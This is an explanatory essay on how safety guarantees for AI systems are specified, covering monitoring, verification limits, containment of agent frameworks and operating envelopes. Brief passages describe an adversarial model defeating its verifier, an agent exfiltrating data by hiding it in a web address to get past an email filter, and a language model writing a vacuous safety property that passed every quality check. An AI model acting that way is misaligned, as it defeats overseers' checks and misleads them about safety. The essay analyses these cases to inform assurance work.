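# The five parts of a safety guarantee for an AI system: certified class, operating envelope, monitoring regime, permitted transformations and tolerated failure probability

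## What a safety guarantee states, and its five parts

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that a stated failure will occur with at most a stated probability, under stated conditions. Engineers have made such claims about aircraft controls and nuclear plants for decades. Researchers are now trying to make them about systems built on neural networks, whose behaviour is learned in training rather than specified in a written design. A guarantee has to specify which systems it covers (the certified class), where they may run (the operating envelope), what monitors them (the monitoring regime), which changes they may undergo (the permitted transformations) and how much failure is tolerable (the tolerated failure probability).

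The claim "this model is safe" leaves all five parts unspecified. Suppose a vendor makes it about an office agent, a program built on a large language model that reads requests from staff and edits the firm's customer database to carry them out. "This model" could mean only the exact version the vendor tested, or also the cheaper one it will ship next month. The claim doesn't specify whether the agent can delete records or only correct phone numbers, whether anyone checks its edits, or whether the firm may rewrite its instructions. "Safe" could mean that the agent never damages a record, or that it damages one rarely enough for nobody to mind. Two people could therefore agree on everything the agent has ever done and still disagree about whether the vendor is right.

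The vendor's sentence cannot be shown to be false. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines a guarantee as a falsifiable property of a deployed system operating in its environment. In 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, the survey found 321 guarantees resting on 423 distinct assumptions. It also reports that authors rarely spell out what they assume about neural networks.

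### The failure condition and the five parts

A safety guarantee needs a failure condition, a precise description of what counts as the harm, before any of its five parts. For the office agent, the condition might be that an episode ends with a record altered or deleted that the request did not cover. An episode is one complete run on one task, usually with several steps or tool calls. Anyone with the request and the logs can check whether this happened. Under this definition, an agent that emails the whole customer list to a stranger has not failed, and neither has one that refuses every request. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that satisfying a constraint is meaningful only relative to the specified constraint and model, so a system can pass one safety test and fail another. It also cites Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), who use a quite different condition and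 count a robot as safe while it can still return to its home state with a chosen probability. The office equivalent would be a database that staff can still restore from backup.

The failure condition needs a time horizon too. Even at one failure in 10,000 episodes, an office that runs 200 episodes a day should expect about seven failures a year.

The certified class, C, is the set of systems to which the guarantee applies. For the office agent, C contains two systems, the full-size model and a compressed version of it, each with the vendor's standard instructions. The operating envelope, E, is the set of environments, inputs, users, tools and permissions within which the guarantee holds. In this example, E is limited to requests in English from logged-in staff, and the agent has write access only to the customer table.

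The monitoring regime, M, covers what is observed while the system runs and the actions that follow. For example, a second program might compare each edit the agent proposes with the request. If the two do not match, the program blocks the edit and switches the agent to read-only mode until a person has reviewed the mismatch. Read-only mode is the fallback, the simpler or safer behaviour that takes over after an alarm.

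The permitted transformations, T, are the changes a certified system may undergo without losing the guarantee. The vendor might allow fixing typos in the instructions and moving the system to a new server. Retraining the model is not on that list, so it requires recertification, which means gathering new evidence. The last part is the tolerated failure probability, ε, the highest probability of failure the guarantee allows per stated unit of exposure, here one in 10,000 per episode.

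### The statement in full

In words: for every system in C, every environment in E and every sequence of changes drawn from T, with M running, the probability of failure within the horizon is at most ε. In symbols, write F for the failure condition, H for the horizon, Seq(T) for the finite sequences of permitted changes (including no change at all) and τ(c) for the system c after the changes τ:

for all c ∈ C, e ∈ E and τ ∈ Seq(T):  Pr[ F occurs within H | τ(c) runs in e under M ] ≤ ε

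The words "for every" make this a claim about the worst case in each set. Suppose the agent fails once in 100,000 episodes in the sales department, which accounts for 99 per cent of the work, and once in 1,000 in the archive, where records are old and oddly formatted. The average is about one failure in 50,000 episodes, within the limit of one in 10,000. The guarantee is still false if E includes the archive, because the failure rate there is ten times the limit. It is also false if the compressed model exceeds the limit, even if the full-size model stays within it.

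Recent work on runtime assurance, the use of monitors and fallbacks to keep a running system safe, has a condition of the same form. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) starts from a certificate that is invalid with probability at most η, whichever generator from a given class proposes the actions. While the certificate is valid, the system stays safe up to a fixed horizon, provided it either carries out a viable action or engages the fallback in time. The class of generators corresponds to C, and η corresponds to ε.

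The probability is taken over whatever still varies once the system, the environment and the changes are fixed: which requests arrive, the random choices in the model's output, and network delays. The requests need a distribution. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the operational profile, a function that gives the probability of each input. A classifier's error is then the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, which matches the "probability of failure on a random demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. An environment e therefore has to include a profile, or at least a set of allowed profiles, because the same agent has different failure rates under different profiles.

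Attackers do not fit this description well, because they look for an input that works and send it as often as it benefits them. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems that excludes deliberate attacks entirely. This is a legitimate choice of operating envelope, as long as the buyer knows about it. A guarantee that covers attackers has to include their strategies in the envelope E and hold against each of them.

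The formula covers sequences of changes because small risks add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) models a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change, with some chance each time of letting an unsafe one through, and requires the sum of those chances to stay finite however long the process runs. If a gate has a 1 per cent chance of accepting each unsafe change, independently of the others, it has about a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one out of a hundred. A guarantee can reduce this accumulated risk by capping the number of changes.

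### When one guarantee is stronger than another

Suppose two guarantees have the same failure condition and horizon. The first is at least as strong as the second when its C, E and T each contain the second's, its ε is no larger, and its M is no more demanding. For C, E, T and ε, this follows from logic alone. A guarantee that holds for every department also holds for the sales department, and a probability below one in 10,000 is also below one in 1,000.

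A guarantee that requires only a weekly look at the logs is better than one that requires a person to approve every edit. But adding that person could make the first guarantee false, because an interruption halfway through a two-step edit can itself leave a record wrong. Ranking guarantees by their monitoring regime, M, therefore requires showing that extra monitoring does no harm.

Many pairs of guarantees can't be ranked by strength. Suppose one vendor covers deletions and promises at most one failure in 1,000 episodes, while another excludes deletions and promises at most one in 100,000. Neither guarantee implies the other, and the better choice depends on whether the buyer's office deletes records. A buyer therefore learns very little from a small tolerated failure probability (ε) alone, because any vendor can achieve one by narrowing the operating envelope until it covers hardly anyone's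 work.

Strengthening a guarantee, unlike weakening it, requires evidence about cases that nobody has yet examined, such as another department, another version of the model or another kind of update. Li and colleagues explain that an analyst proves an abstract guarantee about a model of the system, using data collected beforehand, and that the proof carries over to the real system in its real environment only if certain assumptions connect the two. A common assumption is that the inputs the system receives in use follow the same distribution as the data used in design. If the agent is moved from sales to the archive, that assumption may fail, in which case the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the office.

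Testing has the same limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. The conclusion is only probable because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete such a run about 37 per cent of the time. The paper adds that the result may cease to hold if human drivers later grow more aggressive around driverless cars, even if the car itself has not changed.

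### Guarantee, certificate and safety case

A safety guarantee is a claim, and a certificate is the record that states the claim and the evidence for it. A certificate can expire or be withdrawn. In Levy and Perl's scheme, an authority first fixes the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, and a later retest against the same probability and domain either confirms the certificate or invalidates it. A certificate may expire while the agent is as reliable as ever, or remain in force even though the guarantee it records was never true.

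*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a written argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For the office agent, it would include the test results and the argument for believing that the test requests resemble the real ones. The paper points out a difficulty for AI in particular. Many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so their owners cannot freeze the configuration they assured. If that company updates the model, someone outside the agreement has made a change that T does not permit.

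Aircraft type certification is an older arrangement with all five parts. The type certificate covers a design and every aircraft built to it. The flight manual sets the operating envelope as limits on weight, speed and altitude. Monitoring consists of inspections, cockpit warnings and defect reports. Operators may carry out approved repairs and minor changes, but the manufacturer needs the regulator's approval for a major design change. For the tolerated failure probability, ε, Levy and Perl cite the aerospace guideline ARP 4754, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per working hour on safety-critical functions such as flight control. They add that there is no recorded commercial crash due to a failure in software certified under the companion standard, DO-178. That record depends heavily on what counts as a software failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a new flight-control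 function received a faulty sensor reading and pushed the nose down, as its designers had specified. Regulators had approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967.

### Relatives of the five-part form

No single publication seems to have introduced the five parts together, and the form is best read as an arrangement of elements that several fields developed separately. Levy and Perl come close with their fixed input domain and failure probability (confusingly, they write ε for the domain and δ for the probability). In robotics, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a 2026 survey by Nguyen and colleagues that organises safety around admissible changes, verification gates and boundaries for human oversight, which correspond roughly to the permitted transformations (T) and monitoring regime (M).

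The best-known related definition is that of guaranteed safe AI, by Dalrymple and colleagues. It covers an AI system, or policy (the rule that picks its actions), and three other components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible.

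The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and researchers dispute whether anyone can build a good enough one for open-ended settings. The definition does let us calculate how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most one in a thousand at each step, we can be only about 90 per cent confident that a policy proved safe over 100 steps will be safe in the real world, because 0.999^100 is roughly 0.905.

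The second related idea comes from the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) contrasts two tests for deployment. In ordinary evaluations, developers ask a model a finite set of questions and deploy it if unsafe answers are rare enough, but this doesn't establish how it will answer other questions. Dalrymple wanted to show that, for every starting condition in an infinite family I of plausible ones, the probability that events take an unsafe course is at most p per cent. (Dalrymple uses C for a starting condition, not for the certified class.) One sample specification requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The evidence was to be a proof certificate, a file that a simple, trusted program can check, however clever the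 system that found the proof. This is a narrower meaning of "certificate" than the one used above.

| Part | Guaranteed safe AI definition | Safeguarded AI bound (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Explicit, as the safety specification | Explicit, as a formal specification of unsafe outcomes |
| Certified class | A single system | A single system, the one with the proof |
| Operating envelope | Contained in the world model | Explicit, as the family I |
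| Monitoring regime | Not in the definition, though the world model should be open to monitoring | Not in the bound, though the design allows for run-time checks and a backup controller |
| Permitted transformations | Not in the definition | Not in the bound |
| Tolerated failure probability | Explicit when the verifier gives a bound | Explicit, as p |

Both approaches require a proof about one finished system. That suits the controller of a power grid, but it is awkward for a product whose vendor ships a new version every few weeks, because each version needs a new proof unless somebody first shows that the old one still applies.

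In late 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's machine-learning strand, which was to have trained systems that could carry such proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, previously the technical specialist, took over as director, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such proofs had become less likely. Cybersecurity now comes first among the programme's applications. In September 2026 the programme had £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and was still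 taking funding applications for cybersecurity work. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

So the bound over a family of conditions remains a target, but the programme has given up trying to train its own system to meet it. The new thesis keeps the idea of an upper limit on the probability of harm and addresses more fully the parts missing from the old formula. It envisages certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one composite system, and aims for verified artefacts that survive real-world change. It also raises a practical problem about the certified class. Ammann observes that a regulator who receives a proof from a vendor needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

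## The certified class: which systems the guarantee covers

Ammann's regulator can match a proof to a system only if the certified class, C, has a membership test as well as a description. An authority can define the class by a system's exact identity, its resemblance to a system already judged safe, a property that an inspector can check, or the parts and steps used to build it. Wrongly including even one system is the more serious mistake because it makes the guarantee false, while wrongly excluding a safe system only deprives its owner of the certificate.

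### One exact system

The narrowest class contains a single system, which the vendor can identify with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 standard produces a 256-bit code from a file of any size, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. For the office agent, the vendor would write a manifest covering the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), standard instructions, tools and settings, and would print the hash of the whole package on the certificate. Anyone who has the files can recompute the hash and check it against the certificate. In the earlier example, C contained two systems, the full-size model and the compressed one, so that certificate would list two hashes.

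A matching hash shows that the files are the same, but it doesn't show that they behave well. Two different packages practically never share a hash by accident, so systems are wrongly included in the certified class because of something the vendor left out of the manifest. If the manifest omits the tools, an agent that can delete records has the same hash as one that can only correct phone numbers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps AI companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists access to tools and computing power as possible sources of risk, along with the model's own capabilities. A firm that reaches the model over the internet never holds the files, so it has to trust the vendor about which version produced each answer.

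### Resemblance to a reference model

AI companies often release models in families, and gathering full evidence for every member is expensive. The EU Code offers a shortcut for what it calls a "similarly safe or safer model". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models), demonstrates the safety of Opus and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. The shortcut is in the Code's safety chapter, which according to the European Commission concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting had 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

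The comparison starts from a safe reference model. Either the company has put that model through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the EU's AI Office, or the model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

A new model qualifies for one risk at a time, such as help with cyberattacks. The company must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not know of any difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially. Where its information or measurements are uncertain,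 it must allow a safety margin.

A model that qualifies can go on sale without evaluation by independent outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute copy, the company also need not give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the company need not update its report to the AI Office every six months, though it must justify the comparison when it first reports. A more dangerous model that is wrongly included can therefore reach the market with no outside examination. Several models may also qualify by comparison with the same reference model. If that reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, and this clause does not itself take the dependent models off the market in the meantime.

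A weakness of the scheme is that it counts an older model as a safe reference mainly because the model was already on sale. This matters less over time, because a new model must not score materially higher than its reference, and few new flagship models would meet that condition against a model from early 2025.

A more lasting problem is that similar scores do not establish similar failure rates. Suppose the full-size office agent damages a record once in 20,000 episodes and the compressed version once in 2,000, five times the limit. On a benchmark of 500 episodes, the full-size model has about a 98 per cent chance of a perfect score and the compressed one about 78 per cent, so both would probably score perfectly. Resemblance can help decide where to assign scarce evaluators, but by itself it does not support a numerical bound on the new member's failure rate.

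### Checkable properties and Rice's theorem

An authority can also admit every system that has some property, for example every agent without permission to delete records. An inspector can check for the property by reading the configuration. This rule wrongly includes systems that have the property but can still cause the failure the guarantee is meant to prevent. An agent without permission to delete records would pass the inspection, but it may still be able to destroy a record by overwriting each field with blanks.

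Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out a general test for whether a program ever damages a record, although it would be better to admit programs on that basis because it is what matters. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no question about what programs do, rather than how they are written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text or structure. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a procedure can check by counting them.

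No sorter can take any program's code, always finish, and correctly label the program "safe" or "unsafe", where an unsafe program is one that will at some point delete the customer table. If such a sorter existed, we could write a program that runs it on the program's own code. (Programs can obtain their own code by a standard construction.) The program would delete the table if labelled "safe" and stop without touching anything if labelled "unsafe", so the label would be wrong either way. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use the same argument against a verifier of AI models in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Their adversarial model runs the verifier on itself and then behaves contrary to the verdict.

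In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey dozens of results of this type, including Rice's theorem, and conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a broad class, whether it will keep a fixed goal for ever. Their class includes, for each possible program, a system that simulates the program and switches goals if the program stops.

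These results apply to methods that must work on every program in a very large class. Programmers often prove things about particular programs, and these results don't stop them from proving one safe or from building a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". But if membership in the certified class C must be decided by a test that always finishes, C cannot consist of exactly the safe programs, so any sound test must exclude some safe ones.

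### How much a sound rulebook leaves out

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out how much a sound test must leave out and whether longer rules would help. In his setting, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

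If the rule is never to perform a forbidden action, a gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the action occurs, but no kind of evidence can confirm the safety of every safe program. For two other rules, no kind of evidence can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it has received. If one run has published a line that the other has not, the other may have stopped or may only be slow, so even a leak can be impossible to confirm. The second rule requires the program to eventually answer every request. Answering one request doesn't prove that the program will answer the next, and no finite wait proves that an answer will never come.

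Even a simple program can be hard to certify. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no counterexample, so every practical test run will look harmless.

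Longer rulebooks do not solve the problem. For any sound rulebook whose checking program is n bits long, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook therefore cannot certify the program, which searches for ever and does no harm. Adding the program to the rulebook by hand produces a slightly longer rulebook, which fails to certify another safe program.

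Time limits help in principle. If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can settle whether one misbehaves by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster in the worst case, because some short program forces it to use essentially all the allowed time. The same reasoning answers the objection that real computers are finite. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m states, and an always-correct checker may need roughly that many steps. For m = 300, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

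Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that these worst cases are rare, and he calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". That is less reassuring when the programs come from an AI that has learned, through training or repeated attempts, what gets past the gatekeeper, because those programs are not a random sample.

His most useful result for drawing C is positive. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Programs in between may be on or off the list. In the office, the gatekeeper might have to admit scripts that correct phone numbers and refuse scripts that delete records. The list "scripts that consist only of the update-phone command, with no loops" meets both requirements, and a computer can instantly check whether a script is on it. The list leaves out many harmless scripts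 that nobody in the office needs.

### Building only from proven parts

Melo and colleagues also use the freedom to choose the class. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and they see no reason to deploy arbitrary programs. They start from a finite set of models proven to have the desired property and operations proven to preserve it. Any system a developer builds from these in finitely many steps then has the property too. This class is infinite, but membership is easy to check. The developer submits a list of the parts and steps used, and the inspector confirms that each is approved.

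A wrong inclusion can do far more damage in a class defined by approved operations than in a class containing one system. If one of those operations does not preserve the property, every system built with it loses its proof, including any built later.

Melo and colleagues most want to preserve halting, the guarantee that a system always finishes. One pass through an ordinary neural network consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of network layers. If the input has at most L bits, an inspector could in principle try all 2^L inputs and pass each one with its output to a judge, a function that returns true or false for the pair. In practice there are far too many inputs to try, since a request of 100 characters at 8 bits each has 2^800 possibilities, or about 10^241.

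Looping is the operation most likely to break the guarantee. A language model producing one reply halts because its developers cap the length. An agent calls the model repeatedly until the task seems finished, so it may never halt, and a judge's approval of each reply does not amount to approval of the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter, or a built-in parameter that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They would like the final states to be few enough, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

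They acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned with anybody's values and only makes the question decidable. Even decidability also requires a limit on the size of the input. For example, a program might take an even number greater than 2, test whether it is the sum of two primes, and delete the customer table if it is not. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Most deployed models have an input limit, but a halting requirement alone does not provide one.

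Their other proposal runs the judge on every output as it appears, instead of checking all the inputs in advance. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one that the judge is known to accept. With this filter, any model that halts gives an output the judge accepts for every input. The filter takes extra computation and makes the system somewhat less useful. Writing the judge is the hard part, since nobody has a formal definition for most of the harms people care about.

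### Does the guarantee reach the next version?

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues by name. He accepts that an inspector can in principle check one finite, halting system. His objection is that a general AI may rewrite itself, so the guarantee must also hold for whichever finite system comes next, and checking them one at a time never reaches the end. (He also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether safety survives a system's next modification.)

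The objection rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which shows that no procedure can list exactly the logical statements that are true of all finite structures. For any program, we can write a statement describing a complete run, from start to halt, on a finite grid of times and memory cells. Some finite structure fits this description if the program halts, but none does if it runs forever, in which case the negation of the description is true of all finite structures. A procedure that listed all such truths could therefore confirm that a program never halts whenever that is the case, which Turing's work shows is impossible.

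Gumbau Mezquita is right that a proof about today's system does not by itself cover tomorrow's. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns all finite structures, whereas Melo and colleagues certify only those assembled from approved parts. If a system can change itself only by approved operations, its successors stay in the class and keep the property, by the same step-by-step argument used for the original. The objection applies once a system can leave the class, for example by writing and running code of its own choosing.

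Gumbau Mezquita would answer that a system confined in this way is no longer general, because under his definition a general AI can compute anything computable and modify itself without limit. He establishes that no algorithm can certify every system that is general in this sense, but he does not show that every useful system must be general. Melo and colleagues establish that infinite certifiable classes exist, but they have not shown that such a class contains an agent anyone would want to buy. They describe their article as a restatement of known theorems without an empirical contribution.

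### A class that contains every AI

The filter requires only that the model halt, because the guarantee comes from the judge through which every output passes. Melo and colleagues do not emphasize this feature. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) goes further and lets C contain any AI.

An AI agent acts on the world through an agentic framework, ordinary software that receives the model's chosen actions and carries them out. Moon and Varshney verify the framework, not the model. Each action must be a value of a fixed type, such as "read this file" or "call this tool". The proof treats the AI as a procedure with unspecified contents that may return any value of that type at any step. The framework must produce only permitted effects for every possible sequence of actions, so the proof already covers anything a more capable or more malicious model could do through the interface.

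The proof has two stages. The first defines an abstract model of the framework and proves that every step the model can take obeys the safety policy. The second proves that the concrete design starts in a state that matches the model, and that each of its steps matches an abstract step with the same action, a corresponding effect and the same compliance with the policy. By induction, a run of any length obeys the policy. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified both stages.

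This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because nobody has to predict what the AI will do. In *The Two Boundaries*, a paper from the company Mashin, McCann (2026) explains that a requested action is structured data, and a procedure can always determine whether it carries the required permission, even when no procedure can predict which requests a program will make. McCann adds that such a system will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

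Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. Under the verified policy, an agent can read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the Dafny verifier checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

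For one of the experiment's two test programs, the template for the safety property had no field for the effects that mattered. When the language model could see the program's code, it left the nearest field empty, so the property held only because there was nothing for it to apply to. All three of the quality checks that Moon and Varshney designed still approved the property.

The guarantee assumes effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent can do to the outside world must go through the verified interface. The proof doesn't cover direct calls to the operating system, open network connections, sandbox flaws or hardware faults. It also doesn't cover the Dafny compiler or the short piece of code that turns the model's raw text into typed actions, so the user has to trust both. Any AI can belong to this kind of class, but someone could wrongly include an installation where some route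 bypasses the interface. The guarantee then doesn't cover any model running there, however well it behaves.

The guarantee also depends on how broad the interface's permitted actions are. Moon and Varshney note that if one of them is "run any shell command", the guarantee covers only what holds for arbitrary commands. Even narrow actions can be harmful, depending on their details. McCann describes an agent whose outgoing emails are filtered for sensitive information, but which hides the data in a web address and opens that address with its browsing tool. Putting the browser behind the verified interface stops this only if the policy also restricts which addresses the agent may open.

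Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because judging them requires interpreting what the AI's words mean. Their guarantee therefore doesn't rule out an agent lying to a customer, even if the agent can only send text.

For the office agent, a typed interface could guarantee that no model, however bad, deletes a record or edits anything except a phone number. The failure condition also counted changes to any record the request did not cover. If staff pick the record from a menu, the interface can prevent those changes too. But if they write "please update Smith's number" and the firm has three customers called Smith, the choice of record depends on how the model reads the sentence. The vendor still needs evidence about the model itself for that part of the guarantee, so the certified class has to be narrower.

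## The operating envelope: where and how the system may be used

Evidence about a model comes from particular requests, tools and settings, so it supports a guarantee only for similar conditions. The operating envelope, E, specifies the conditions the guarantee covers. Engineers can write it as a list, a mathematical set of inputs, or a family of probability distributions over situations, and what they can prove depends on the form they choose.

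### Lists, sets and distributions

An operating envelope is easiest to read as a list of conditions, such as "requests in English from logged-in staff". Anyone can use the list to decide whether a case falls within the envelope, and software can often refuse cases that don't. But the list proves little about how the system behaves, because "requests in English" covers an endless variety of sentences. The vendor has to test across the list, and ten conditions with four settings each give 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million.

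A mathematical set allows a much stronger result. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a reference photograph by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. For a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the set can contain more than 10⁹⁶⁴ images, far too many to test individually, but a verifier can check them all at once. It gives each pixel a range and works out the range of every later quantity in the network. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes 2a − b must produce a value between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" still exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, the classifier will label every image in the set "stop sign".

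That proof involves no probability, but the set rarely matches the changes that occur on a road. Moving the camera slightly changes the pixels along every sharp edge by far more than 8 levels, so the new photograph is outside the set even if a person would barely notice the difference. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) lists natural drift among the things that such certificates miss.

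Defining the envelope as a family of distributions suits a guarantee with a tolerated failure probability. Suppose the office agent fails once in 100,000 episodes on the mix of requests that the vendor tested. If the envelope admits any mix in which no kind of request is more than five times as common as in the tests, failures can be at most five times as frequent, or one in 20,000, which is within the limit of one in 10,000. If the envelope instead lets 5 per cent of requests be anything, the bound rises to just over 5 per cent, because the agent might fail on every one of those requests.

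A guarantee that is false when E admits each department separately can also become true under this form. In the earlier example, the agent failed once in 100,000 sales episodes and once in 1,000 archive episodes. If archive work is a share s of all episodes, the overall failure rate is (1 − s)/100,000 + s/1,000, which stays within one in 10,000 if s is at most about 9 per cent. An envelope with that cap makes the guarantee true, but people who work in the archive still experience a failure rate ten times the stated limit.

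Tests inside an envelope may not reveal how a system will behave outside it. Shakhovska and colleagues prove this with two models and an input feature that is zero in every test. One model ignores the feature and the other gives it a large weight. Both give identical answers in testing, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and any other measure computed from inputs, labels and outputs. When the feature appears in real use, the second model gets answers wrong. For the office agent, the feature might be a code word that no test request contained. An evaluator can tell the models apart before release only by examining their internals, which a firm cannot do if it reaches a vendor's model over the internet. The theorem does not show that such pairs are common.

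Shakhovska and colleagues prefer to measure the boundary rather than declare it. Their "competence envelope" is the region of operating conditions in which a model's predictions and explanations both meet a stated standard. They track data drift, data scarcity, tampering and failing hardware, and warn that a guarantee proved under drift alone may not hold when data is also scarce.

### The operational design domain

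The list form is most developed for driverless cars, where engineers call it the operational design domain. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a hierarchy of attributes for writing one. It applies mainly to level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and level 4 cars, which need nobody to take over while they stay within their domain. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its domain would have no limits.

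ISO distinguishes static attributes, which describe the place, from dynamic ones. Static attributes include the zone, the type and shape of the road, the drivable area, the junctions and the signs, while dynamic attributes cover weather, light, other traffic and connectivity. A robotaxi's domain might be limited to divided roads in one county with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, in daylight or under street lights, in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour and with a working mobile connection. The numerical rain limit is important because engineers can measure rainfall but can disagree about what counts as "light rain".

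The standard also covers the conditions the car will meet, which ISO calls the target operational domain. A guarantee is useful only if these conditions fall inside the design domain. A car designed for dry roads would be outside its design domain on most days in Bergen, where it rains often.

California requires the list by law. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer must identify the domain and certify that it designed its cars to be unable to drive themselves outside it. It must list restricted conditions, such as bad weather or certain types of road, and explain how the car detects weather it cannot handle. Before its first deployment, the manufacturer of an ordinary car must also complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the domain.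 If the domain had the million combinations described above, that would be about one mile for every 21 combinations.

No design can guarantee that a car stays inside its domain, because fog can form while the car is on the road. The rules therefore also require the manufacturer to describe what the car does after an exit, such as handing over to a driver, moving out of the traffic lanes, or continuing to a place where it can stop. The aim is usually a "minimal risk condition". Before the 2026 changes, the *California Code of Regulations* defined this as a low-risk condition that the car adopts automatically if its driving system fails or a human driver does not take over when asked. The monitoring regime, M, is responsible for detecting the exit.

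The envelope can also shrink while the cars are running. When an emergency official sends a message closing an area, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it, as Automotive Fleet reports.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The DMV restricted the domain of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2026. On 21 November 2025, it had approved a larger domain that included San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

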